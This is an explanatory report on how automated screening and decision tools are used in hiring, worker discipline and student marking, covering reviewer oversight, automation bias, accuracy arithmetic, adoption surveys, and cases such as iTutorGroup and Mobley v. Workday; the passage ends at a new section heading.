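# Automated Decision Tools in Hiring, Dismissal and Student Evaluation, and Their Effect on Human Judgement

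## What the tools do and where a person is supposed to decide

An automated decision tool is software that scores, ranks, flags or decides about a person from recorded data. Some tools follow fixed rules, some apply a statistical model fitted to past cases, and some pass the data to a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Employers use these tools to sift job applications, to schedule and assess staff, and sometimes to discipline or dismiss them. Schools and universities use them to mark work and to identify students who may be cheating or at risk of failing. The organisation usually appoints a reviewer to check the output, who may be a recruiter, a manager, a teacher or an examiner. How much the reviewer can correct depends first on where in the process they stand.

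In the first of three invented cases, a woman applies for a call-centre job along with 1,999 other people. Software scores her CV 61 out of 100 and sends her a rejection the same night, because the employer set the pass mark at 70. A recruiter could have intervened when setting the pass mark, or by reading the applications that fell below it before the rejections went out. After that, only a complaint would lead anyone to read her CV.

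A warehouse worker carries a scanner that records every item he picks. When his rate falls below target for the third week running, the system drafts a written warning and puts it in his supervisor's queue. The supervisor can ask what happened before she signs it. He spent two days training a new starter, which the scanner does not record. If the company let the system issue warnings by itself, he would have to file a grievance to get a hearing.

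A pupil hands in a history essay and software gives it 11 out of 20. Her teacher sees the mark and can read the essay before entering the mark in the record, but has only one evening to get through all thirty essays.

### What comes out of the software

| Output | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A number or grade for one person | A CV gets 61 points out of 100 |
| Rank | A person's position among others | An applicant stands 212th of 2,000 |
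| Cut-off | The score or rank below which a case fails or goes unread | Nobody under 70 points reaches a recruiter |
| Flag | A warning that someone may have broken a rule or may be at risk, which should prompt a closer look | A university system lists a student as likely to drop out |
| Recommendation | A proposed decision that waits for a person | "Invite to interview" appears beside a name |
| Automatic action | A step that the software carries out without waiting | The system cancels a worker's shift after a low performance score |

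Real products combine several of these tools. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe hiring software as a chain. A parser turns the CV into data fields, a matching algorithm compares the fields with the job, a ranking system orders the applicants, and a filtering threshold determines who advances. Different companies often supply the components, and the employer adds its own settings. An early mistake therefore affects the later steps. If the parser misses a job title, the match is weaker, the rank drops and the applicant falls below the cut-off, even though the cut-off worked as the employer intended. Sharma and Molamohammadi likewise point out that a parser that shows no bias on its own can still contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking algorithm and threshold.

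It also matters whether the cut-off is a score or a rank. If the cut-off is 70 points, an applicant passes or fails on her own CV. If the employer takes the top 50, she can fail because stronger candidates applied that week, even if her score is correct.

An automatic action takes effect if nobody does anything, while a recommendation does not. The difference is less clear in practice, since a manager who approves a queue of 200 recommendations with one click has turned them into automatic actions.

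### Four places for the reviewer

A person can act before the tool runs, by choosing what it measures, correcting its input records and setting the cut-off. This is the stage to catch mistakes that affect whole groups of people, such as a rule that penalises career breaks or a picking target that ignores training duties. Someone involved only at this stage never learns what the tool did with any particular applicant. In a less common version, the reviewer judges the case before seeing the tool's answer, which at least reveals disagreements.

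The second possibility is to review every case after the tool has run. In principle, this catches all wrongful rejections (people who met the standard and lost out), all wrongful flags (warnings about people who did nothing wrong or were not at risk), and all the unsuitable people the tool let through. But it takes much longer than the automated screening. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite processing speeds of about one CV per second, so the software takes a little over half an hour to process 2,000 applications. A recruiter who spends three minutes on each needs 100 hours. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, in *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), a genuine human role in each decision for each candidate will often be impractical for organisations with large volumes of applications.

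Most organisations that face this arithmetic will be tempted to review only selected cases, and their choice of cases determines which errors they can catch. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 applicants meet the standard. The software passes 150 people, of whom 120 meet it and 30 do not. A recruiter who reads those 150 with perfect judgement removes the 30, but the 80 qualified people below the cut-off stay rejected because she never sees them. With flags, the blind spot is reversed. A lecturer who looks only at flagged students can clear the innocent ones but will not find a cheat whom the software missed. Reviewing a random sample of the unread cases is more useful for estimating the number of errors than for correcting them. If the recruiter also reads 100 of the 1,850 rejected CVs, chosen at random, she should find about four qualified people, enough to suspect that there are several dozen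 more.

Last, a person may review a decision only when someone appeals it. Appeals can catch errors that hurt someone, but only if that person knows about the decision, suspects a mistake and thinks a complaint is worth the effort. They will almost never catch errors in a person's favour. Appeals probably work better for dismissed workers, who know their own records, than for job applicants. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that applicants lack access to the scoring methods and filtering criteria, and that some do not know that software screened them.

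Employers seem to misjudge which of these arrangements they have. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its report, *Recruitment rewired* (2026), mainly found that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), most of the employers believed that their tools only supported decisions. *Algorithms in the hiring room*, a commentary by the law firm Browne Jacobson, suggests that the mistake arises when a recruiter reviews a shortlist and the employer assumes that this review covers every applicant. In the example above, the recruiter decided about 150 people, but no one decided about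 the other 1,850.

The ICO's evidence is limited because the employers volunteered and the regulator did not audit them. But firms that offer to discuss their hiring with a regulator are unlikely to be the most careless, so the finding may well understate the problem.

### One wrong recommendation, read in three ways

Placing a reviewer at the right point in the process does not determine how they will treat the tool's output. In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper with nine years of experience submits a two-column CV. The parser cannot read the second column, so the software recommends rejecting her for lack of relevant experience. Three recruiters receive this recommendation.

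One recruiter confirms the tool's result without opening the CV, because the tool has seemed reliable all week and 140 applications are waiting. This is complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes call for. If the tool almost never made mistakes and the stakes were low, skipping the check would be reasonable rather than complacent.

Another recruiter opens the CV, reads about the nine years, and rejects the bookkeeper anyway because she assumes the software must have picked up something she cannot see. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. The two conditions overlap, since someone who has stopped looking will also end up following the output, but they call for different remedies. A shorter queue might help the recruiter who never opened the CV, but it would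 do little for the one who read it.

A colleague dislikes having software judge people, so he ignores the recommendation and invites the bookkeeper to interview, also without reading her CV. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a tool's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. It does not include rejecting a bad tool's advice after looking at the evidence, which is good reviewing. The colleague's habit happens to produce the right result here, but it would also lead him to reject sound recommendations, and if the tool is more accurate than he is over a year's cases, he does harm overall.

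The employer's log for the three recruiters shows two confirmations and one override (a decision that departs from the tool's output). A reader could not tell from the log that one recruiter read the CV and the other two did not.

### Why three kinds of accuracy need separate measurement

An applicant depends on how accurate the tool and the reviewer are when they work together. A vendor's accuracy figure normally describes the tool alone, and an employer's claim that its recruiters are experienced describes only the reviewers. These two claims are not enough to determine the combined accuracy.

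The call-centre example shows why. The software makes 110 errors in 2,000 cases (30 people wrongly passed and 80 wrongly rejected), so it is right 94.5% of the time. The recruiter, in this idealised case, is always right about the CVs she reads, but she reads only the shortlist, so she corrects the 30 wrong passes and never sees the 80 wrong rejections. Together they are right 96% of the time. That figure overstates how well they do, because 90% of the applicants do not meet the standard and a tool that rejected everybody would be right 90% of the time. They reach 96% while rejecting 80 of the 200 qualified people, so any serious evaluation has to report wrongful rejections separately.

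For yes-or-no decisions there is a simple identity, with every term a share of all cases:

accuracy together = accuracy of the tool + overrides that fix an error − overrides that spoil a correct output

A reviewer who never overrides the tool adds nothing, however skilled she is, and one who overrides it freely can make decisions less accurate than either would alone. Suppose the tool is right in 89 cases out of 100 and the reviewer would be right in 85 on her own. If she overrides 20 of the tool's outputs and only 5 of those were wrong, the pair is right in 79 cases. If she had overridden only those 5, the pair would have been right in 94. The gain comes from knowing when to disagree with the tool, and testing the tool or the reviewer alone does not measure that.

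Research on the tool alone can still reveal serious flaws. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) audited eight widely used AI platforms with fictitious CVs. One experiment varied signals of race and gender in otherwise matched CVs. The other used CVs that did not fit the job or that Webster had manipulated with keywords. Several models that looked relatively unbiased in the first experiment could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience in the second. They treated groups alike because they hardly distinguished between candidates. The audit cannot show whether a competent recruiter would correct some of these errors or accept them.

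People's impressions of the decisions they make with these tools are weak evidence of how good those decisions are. When the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed managers about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, 60% said it improved the quality of their decisions. They may be right, but nobody had compared those decisions with a correct answer. In hiring, a correct answer is hard to find because employers see how the people they hired perform but almost never learn how the rejected applicants would have done.

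The same identity explains why a low override rate is so uninformative. The rate counts good and bad overrides together, so if a tool is right 90% of the time and reviewers override 2% of its outputs, the combined accuracy can be anywhere from 88% to 92%. The rate is also a poor measure of attention. A 2% override rate could come from a careful reviewer who catches every error of a tool that errs in 2% of cases, or from a reviewer who glances at the screen and catches one in ten errors of a tool that errs in 20% of cases. An attentive reviewer may also override rarely because they lack the authority to act on their disagreement, or because they share the tool's mistakes, for instance when both overrate graduates of the same few universities. Distinguishing these explanations requires cases with known answers, or a second person who judges a sample of cases without seeing the tool's output.

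### How widely organisations use them

The most specific figures on hiring come from Germany. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026), in *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, surveyed managers in 440 establishments in 2025 and found that about 11% used AI to pre-select applications. The sample favoured industries with a high potential for AI and left out workplaces with fewer than 50 employees, so the share across the whole economy is probably lower. Use of AI anywhere in personnel work, including pilots, rose from 18% in 2024 to 25% in 2025. Among the 160 establishments that took part in both years, it rose only from 16% to 17%, so the larger increase may overstate the trend.

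The staffing company Randstad (2025) and the economic research institute ifo surveyed 538 German HR managers. Of the firms that use AI in recruiting, 33% use it to analyse CVs or questionnaires and 31% to pre-select applicants. These percentages are compatible with the much lower 11% because they exclude firms that don't use AI in recruiting.

American figures are less satisfactory. Official data cover AI in general, not hiring specifically. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. HR is not among the three most common functions. Figures on hiring decisions come from commercial polls, which disagree sharply about how often AI rejects candidates without human review. *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets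 Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026), based on a MyPerfectResume poll of 1,000 HR employees, reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions. WICPA's news item *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) adds that 65% of hiring managers said AI automatically rejects applicants before a human reviews them. A poll by the careers company Resume Genius, covered by CPA Practice Advisor in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, found similar overall use, at nearly 80%. But only 6% of its respondents said that AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review, while 19% said that it screens some out under rules that people wrote. Differences in wording may explain part of the gap between 65% and 6%, but neither figure deserves much weight.

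In management the tools are more common, at least on a broad definition. The OECD's survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries covered 15 uses, from allocating schedules to tracking location, and counted software whether or not it involved AI. At least one such tool was in use at 90% of firms in the United States, 79% on average in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. Tools that sanction poor performance, the ones closest to discipline and dismissal, were much rarer, at 14% of firms across all six countries. Workers report lower exposure than managers do. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (Joint Research Centre, 2025), which surveyed all EU member states in 2024 and 2025, found that algorithmic systems automatically set the working time of 24% of workers and allocated tasks to 21%. Other forms were much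 less common. The two surveys need not conflict, because a firm can have a tool that affects only some of its staff.

In the 2024 round of TALIS, the OECD's international survey of teachers, an average of 36% of teachers in OECD countries had used AI in their work. Of those users, 26% used it to assess or mark student work, 29% to review data on participation or performance, and 31% to write feedback or messages to parents (Euronews, 2025). This suggests that roughly 9% of all teachers (26% of 36%) used AI for marking. In Korea, where 43% of teachers used AI and 31% of those used it for marking, the same calculation gives about 13%. The OECD thinks uptake has probably grown since then.

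## How screening software decides which applicants a person sees

A recruiter who uses screening software normally starts from a list that the software has shortened and ranked. An application goes through several steps before it reaches that list, and it loses some of what the applicant wrote at each one. In a hypothetical case, a distribution company advertises for a stock controller, and Ruth uploads her CV. She ran the stores of a 400-bed hospital for eleven years, then stopped work for fourteen months to care for her father.

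### From the CV to the shortlist

The parser extracts the text and sorts it into fields for employers, job titles, dates, qualifications and skills. It tends to leave out anything that doesn't fit a field. Ruth explains the fourteen-month gap in one line of her CV, but the parsed record has only the dates on either side of it.

The software then applies knock-out questions, which the employer writes and which usually take a yes or a no. The company asks whether applicants hold a current forklift licence. Ruth's expired in March and she has booked the renewal test for next Tuesday, so she ticks "no". A recruiter might well wait a week for someone with eleven years' experience, but the form has no space for a test date, and one wrong answer ends the application. Knock-out questions save everyone time when the requirement is absolute, such as a nurse's registration, but they reject people the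 employer might have hired when the requirement is only a preference.

If the company had left that question out, Ruth would have gone on to matching, where the software compares her record with the job description. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) quotes answers in which Workday, a large American vendor of HR software, described its version of this step. A feature called Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job posting and the application, then reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". It can also return "pending" or "unable to score". The grade comes without reasons, so a recruiter who sees "fair" cannot tell whether the applicant lacks a skill, described it in unusual words or listed it in a way the software failed to parse. "Unable to score" reflects a limit of the software,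 but a recruiter who sorts the list by grade may treat it much like "low".

Ranking hides how far apart applicants scored. First place may be twenty points ahead of second, while 50th is only a tenth of a point ahead of 51st. The cut-off then reduces the ranking to who is in and who is out. If the company reads 50 applications, its recruiter sees a shortlist of 50 names and nothing about anyone else. If Ruth is 51st, nothing prompts the recruiter to ask whether the reason was the gap in her dates, her use of "stores" where the advertisement had "inventory", or a strong field that week.

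### Matching by keywords and by language model

Early screening tools looked for keyword matches and patterns of qualifications, according to *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025). If an advertisement asks for "inventory management" and an applicant who did that work for eleven years writes "ran the stores", a simple keyword matcher gives her no credit for it unless somebody has entered the two phrases as synonyms. It does give credit to an applicant who lists "inventory management" as a skill without having done the work.

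A language model can treat the two phrases as nearly equivalent because it has learned from large amounts of text which expressions occur in similar contexts. In one common design, the model converts the CV and the job description into long lists of numbers, and the software measures how similar the lists are. In another, the software gives the model both texts and prompts it to produce a grade. Either design would probably help Ruth.

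The drawback is that mistakes become harder to trace. With a keyword matcher, the recruiter can find the missing word and add it to the list, but a closeness score has no such list. If the model writes out reasons for a grade, those reasons may not be what produced it. A model's scores can also depend on things unrelated to the job. Aka and colleagues cite research in which language models scored CVs higher for women but lower for Black men with otherwise comparable credentials. A model that handles synonyms may still judge careers badly, as several did in Webster's audit.

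Both methods rely on what applicants say they can do. Aka and colleagues used an AI interviewer to check the stated skills of 720 applicants for a junior developer job. The interviews indicated that 21% had claimed proficiency in at least one of three required technologies that they were not familiar with. This figure depends on the accuracy of the AI interviewer, and two of the researchers work at micro1, which makes it. But even half that rate would matter in a ranking, because each applicant who overstates her skills can push an honest one below the cut-off.

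### What careful reading can repair

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a set of jobs and 100 of them are suitable. The recruiter reads the top 50, of whom 35 are suitable.

| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the shortlist | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Never shown to the recruiter | 65 | 885 | 950 |
| All applicants | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The software's list of 50 applicants includes 35 who are suitable, while a random 50 would include about five. The recruiter can improve the list by reading carefully and removing the 15 unsuitable applicants. But as in the call-centre example, careful reading cannot recover the other 65 of the 100 suitable applicants, because the software left them off the list.

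Whether this is a problem for the employer depends on how many people it needs. With ten vacancies, 35 suitable candidates are plenty, and the employer loses only if some of the best were among the 65 screened out. With 60 vacancies, it will run short and may conclude that talent is scarce. The loss to the 65 applicants is the same either way, and it grows if other employers using the same software also reject them.

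Recruiters rarely search the unread applications because it takes so much time. About one in 15 of the 950 comes from a suitable person. At three minutes per application, the recruiter would spend roughly 44 minutes for each suitable person she found, so an employer with enough candidates has little economic reason to read them all.

The shortlist can also conceal unequal treatment. Suppose that 40 of the 100 suitable applicants are over 40 years old, and that the top 50 includes 4 of them and 31 of the 60 younger ones. The software has selected 10% of the suitable older applicants and 52% of the suitable younger ones. A recruiter who then treats both groups alike does not correct the disparity. She would see few older people on her list, but she could not tell whether the software had excluded older applicants or few had applied.

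### A fixed rule that rejected people by age

Even a simple rule in screening software can exclude a whole group of applicants. iTutorGroup, a group of companies, hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, alleged that the group had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants this way, according to the EEOC (2023). In a settlement, the group agreed to pay them $365,000, or less than $1,825 each. It had already stopped hiring in the United States, but if it starts again, it must invite the rejected applicants to interview and may not ask for dates of birth.

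The group denied the allegations, according to the trade publication HR Dive, and no court ruled on them because the parties settled. According to HR Dive's account of the complaint, one applicant gave her real date of birth and was rejected immediately. About a day later she applied again, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview.

According to the law firm Seyfarth, the complaint in this case described only a form that asked for dates of birth and software that rejected people above certain ages. It did not mention AI or machine learning, although many news reports called this an AI case. The rule's simplicity helped expose it, because an applicant could change one field and see the outcome change. A model that weighs hundreds of features might disadvantage older people through graduation years, length of career or dated job titles,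 and an applicant who changed one of these might see no difference.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday concerns software of this less transparent kind. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued in February 2023. He claims that Workday's screening tools discriminate against applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. According to his allegations, as summarized in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he had applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's platform and been rejected every time. He says he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. Another job, at Hewlett Packard, had requirements that he says mirrored those of the work he was already doing there as a contractor. No court has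 found that Workday's tools discriminate. Every ruling so far has dealt with whether he may bring the claims and who may join him.

Mobley sued the vendor, Workday, and none of the employers, but the federal statutes apply to employers and employment agencies. Workday argued that a software company is neither. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's chronology of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because it did not support his argument that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent of the employers. She allowed him to try again.

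Lin let the amended complaint proceed in July 2024 on the agent theory, which the EEOC had supported in a brief to the court, as Seyfarth reports. The statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. Lin reasoned that if an employer delegates a traditional function, such as rejecting candidates, whoever performs it can be liable for discriminating, whether a person or a program does the work. To illustrate the gap the law would otherwise have, she asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly built a tool to screen out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. The employers would not know, so they would not have discriminated intentionally, and nobody would be liable if the law did not reach the vendor.

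The agent theory does not cover every software company. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and deletes those over 40, Lin wrote, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. By the same reasoning, a vendor whose software only carried out a rule like the one alleged against iTutorGroup would probably not be liable as an agent, but the employer that wrote the rule would still be liable. Lin treated Workday differently because Mobley alleged that its tools recommend some candidates and reject others.

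Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself and had alleged no facts showing that Workday recruits candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. The disparate impact claim survived. Such a claim alleges that a practice puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. At this stage a judge must assume that the factual allegations are true and decide only whether they make a plausible claim, so the ruling is important for the law on vendors but is not evidence of what Workday's software does.

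In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim as a "collective". The legal standard for this step was also low. Lin described it as close to a plausibility test, and she allowed Workday to challenge the group once the parties had exchanged evidence. Workday objected that it does not recommend or screen out anyone, and that its AI could not reject an applicant without some participation by the employer. Lin replied by quoting the company's own description of Candidate Skills Match. She held that Mobley's theory was that the tools participate in the decision, which they can do without rejecting anyone automatically. In July 2025 she extended the group to people whose applications had gone through HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired.

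In the next substantial ruling, on 22 June 2026, Lin held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday had allegedly taken part in the unlawful conduct from its Californian headquarters, CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* reports. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software picks up proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment. The parser would have created such a proxy in Ruth's application by keeping the gap and dropping the reason for it. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure to add it.

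In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, which could cover millions of people. According to lawyers at Duane Morris, a firm that follows such litigation, the plaintiffs' experts calculate that rejections of Black applicants exceeded the expected number by more than 18 standard deviations, and those of women by more than 15. These figures make chance an implausible explanation, but they depend heavily on the number of applicants and are a poor guide to the size of the gap. If employers rejected 81% of a million Black applicants and 80% of a million others, the difference would be almost 18 standard deviations. A gap in rejection rates also doesn't by itself identify the cause, which could be the software, the recruiters or differences between the applicants.

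The plaintiffs also point out that many rejections arrived very soon after the application, often at night or at weekends. This is decent evidence that no person read those applications. It is weaker evidence that Workday's AI was responsible, because an employer's own knock-out question would also trigger quick rejections at any hour.

Workday replied on 10 November 2026. According to a Reuters report carried by Boursorama, the company argued that the plaintiffs had not shown that it made hiring decisions for its customers, so no common evidence could settle the claims of the whole class. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday's description of itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The three features in dispute are Candidate Skills Match, a second tool that measures how well an application fits the vacancy,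 and a third that searches for past applicants to suggest. Workday says two different companies built these features and each customer chooses whether to switch them on.

In a separate motion, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argues that for the overwhelming majority of them, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that, if Lin agrees, Workday wants her to dismiss their claims but leave each of them free to sue alone. She had not ruled on the request when that report appeared on 12 November. Bot Mutiny gives 9 March 2027 as the hearing date for both motions.

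Some of Workday's points are strong. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Somebody whose application never went through the disputed features cannot blame them for a rejection. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is less persuasive, because people who join a lawsuit over repeated rejections will report rejections from both groups. To learn whether the features make a difference, someone would have to compare the success rates of all applicants at the two sets of employers.

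The claim that customers decide can also be true when no one reads many of the applications. "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring process," a Workday spokesperson told ITPro in June for its article *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. A recruiter who reads only the applications graded "strong" and rejects all the others with one click has made every decision, and so has full control in this sense. Neither side's published arguments establish what the recruiters at those 112 employers did with the grades, which is what applicants need to know.

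The courts may not answer this question soon. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) discusses two other recent decisions which show that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim even if the court never establishes whether the employer used AI.

### An interviewer that leaves the decision to people

Software can also give recruiters more information about applicants. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a field experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The voice agent disclosed that it was an AI and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a standardised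 test of language and analytical skills. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to make an offer.

Of the applicants assigned to a human interviewer, 8.70% received a job offer, compared with 9.73% of those assigned to the AI interviewer. That is an increase of 12%, or about ten extra offers per 1,000 applicants. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's university, reports that about 60% of the firm's recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality.

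Jabarian and Henkel think that the AI drew out more of the information recruiters need. On average its interviews covered more topics, and 42% of them counted as comprehensive, against 39% of those conducted by people. That gap is small, and recruiters had conducted the human-led interviews they judged but had taken no part in the AI-led ones. People may be more generous, or fairer, when they judge an interview they did not conduct. But if the recruiters had only become more lenient, the additional hires would probably have dropped out sooner, and instead the numbers who started and stayed rose by more than the number of offers.

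When applicants could choose between an AI interviewer and a recruiter, 78% chose the AI, and those with lower test scores were more likely to choose it. In a survey, 3.30% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a recruiter. But 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and the voice agent had technical problems in 7% of cases.

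The results come from one firm and one type of job, and a month is a short time to judge a hire. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study, but the firm had no part in the analysis. More important here, the researchers randomised only applicants who had already passed an initial screening. Their experiment can show how well an AI gathers evidence for a recruiter, but it provides no information about the applicants removed by that screening.

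When a tool gathers evidence, a recruiter can see and correct its mistakes. If she finds that the voice agent cut an applicant off, or never asked about her last job, she can discount the interview or call the applicant back. Her skill is no help when a tool removes applicants from view, as the ranking did to the 65 suitable applicants, because she never sees the mistake. The AI interviewer could also hide applicants if the firm used its output differently, even with no change to the technology. If PSG had told the voice agent to score every interview and had shown its recruiters only the top tenth, they would not have seen most applicants.

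Large numbers of applicants push employers towards that kind of use. In the main experiment by Aka and colleagues, micro1's AI interviewer replaced CV screening as the first stage for most of the roughly 37,000 applicants for the developer job. Recruiters then chose 35 finalists from this group and 35 from a comparison group, where they used CVs scored by a conventional algorithm. The final interviewers, who did not know which group each finalist came from, passed 54% of the AI group and 34% of the others. That is about 19 people against 12, and the difference has a standard error of 12 percentage points, so the result is consistent with anything from no benefit to a very large one.

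About 23,000 people were invited to the AI interview and 24% completed it, so roughly 17,500 dropped out before a recruiter had anything to look at. For the remaining 5,500, the recruiters had a recording, a transcript and a report that labelled each skill from "not familiar" to "senior". Watching half an hour of video for each applicant would have taken 2,750 hours, so the recruiters almost certainly relied on the labels for most of the sorting that produced the 35 finalists.

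## How reviewers learn to stop checking

A reviewer can also miss an error in a case that does reach her, because she no longer opens the files. Few reviewers start out that way. Suppose an insurance company hires Nadia to approve or override its screening software's recommendations, and for the first few days she reads every application. The software is wrong in 2% of cases and she catches half of those errors, so on average she finds one error in every 100 applications. There is a 60% chance that she finds none in her first 50, in which case she will have spent hours reaching the same answers as the software.

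The reviewer's experience also makes the software look better than it is. An error she misses looks to her like a correct recommendation, so if she catches half of the errors, she sees an error rate of 1% when the real one is 2%. Once she stops checking, she has no evidence of how accurate the software is. If it gets worse after an update, or when the company advertises a new kind of job, she will keep confirming its recommendations.

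### What a check is worth to the reviewer

If Nadia thinks only of her own time, a check pays when

error rate × chance of catching the error × her own loss from an uncaught error > cost of the check

If an uncaught error takes her an hour on average, mostly in answering complaints and redoing work, and a check takes one minute, then each check saves her an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 60 = 0.6 minutes, which is less than the minute it takes. Checking would save her time overall if the software erred in more than 3.3% of cases, if each uncaught error took her more than 100 minutes, or if she could do a check in under 36 seconds.

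This calculation leaves out the applicant, who bears most of the loss. If the errors are wrongful rejections and each one takes the equivalent of a 40-hour working week from the applicant, a check is worth an average of 24 minutes to applicants. Skipping it is complacent, but it is still a sensible use of Nadia's own time.

By the same calculation, better software can lead to worse decisions. With software that is wrong in 4% of cases, a check is worth 1.2 minutes to Nadia, so she keeps reading. Out of 1,000 cases, the software gets 40 wrong and she catches 20, so the other 20 get through. Then the company buys an upgrade that is wrong in only 3% of cases. A check is now worth 0.9 minutes, so she stops reading, and all 30 errors get through.

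Economic models of the problem contain similar thresholds. In one version of the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), a person works at full effort until the tool's reliability q reaches (β − γ)/β, where γ is the cost of effort and β reflects what effort can add. This means the person makes an effort as long as (1 − q) × β > γ, which has the same form as Nadia's sum. At the threshold, effort drops abruptly and output falls with it.

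People seem to respond to roughly these quantities, though hardly anyone calculates them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, cites earlier research in which reliance on automation depended on trust, workload and the system's reliability.

### Rejected applicants leave no record

An hour is a high estimate of what Nadia herself loses from a wrongful rejection. If she passes someone unsuitable, an interviewer will probably notice within a fortnight and may complain to her, but if she confirms the rejection of someone who would have been excellent, she hears nothing. She therefore loses almost nothing by missing a wrongful rejection, and gains almost nothing by checking for one, however often the software is wrong. She will learn to take care over the people she lets through and to confirm rejections without checking them.

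The reviewer's employer knows no more than she does. Suppose two companies each shortlist 150 people, 120 of them suitable, but one has rejected 80 suitable applicants and the other only 8. Interviewers at both companies would report the same share of suitable applicants. An employer can tell a reviewer which of the rejections she confirmed were wrong only if it hires some low-scoring applicants anyway or adds cases with known answers to her queue.

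Hiring reviewers can go for years without learning that they rejected a good applicant. Reviewers of dismissals and exam marks get somewhat more feedback, through grievances and appeals.

### Targets, and the price of disagreeing

Hourly targets limit how many decisions a reviewer can check, even if she wants to check them all. If Nadia needs 15 seconds to confirm a recommendation and another minute to check it, a target of 60 decisions an hour leaves her time to check 45 of them. At 120 an hour she can check 30, a quarter of the cases. Her manager can see at once that she is behind but may never find out that she made a wrong decision, so when she can't both check properly and meet the target, she will probably meet the target.

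Many systems also let a reviewer confirm with one click but require a written reason for an override. The few minutes of typing discourage overrides less than the risk of blame does. If Nadia overrides a rejection and the applicant turns out badly, the file contains her name and her reasoning, whereas she can point to the software if she confirms a wrong recommendation. This gives her a reason to agree with the software in doubtful cases, even when she thinks it is probably mistaken. Requiring a reason might prevent some careless overrides of correct recommendations, for example by a recruiter who invites everyone to interview because he dislikes software, but the rule demands no explanation from reviewers who agree.

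Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters between September and December 2025 about their use of generative AI. Many felt they had to use it because their superiors demanded it, applicants were using it too, or they needed to get through more work. They reported only marginal gains in efficiency.

The recruiters also believed they kept the final say, although the tools had often generated the job requirements, interview rubrics and summaries on which they based their decisions. This makes errors harder to catch, because a recruiter who compares a recommendation with a summary from the same tool will not notice what the summary omits. She may spend as long checking as before and catch fewer errors. These are the recollections of a small group out of the 560 people the researchers approached on LinkedIn, so they cannot show how common the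 problem is.

### What researchers found in control rooms and cockpits

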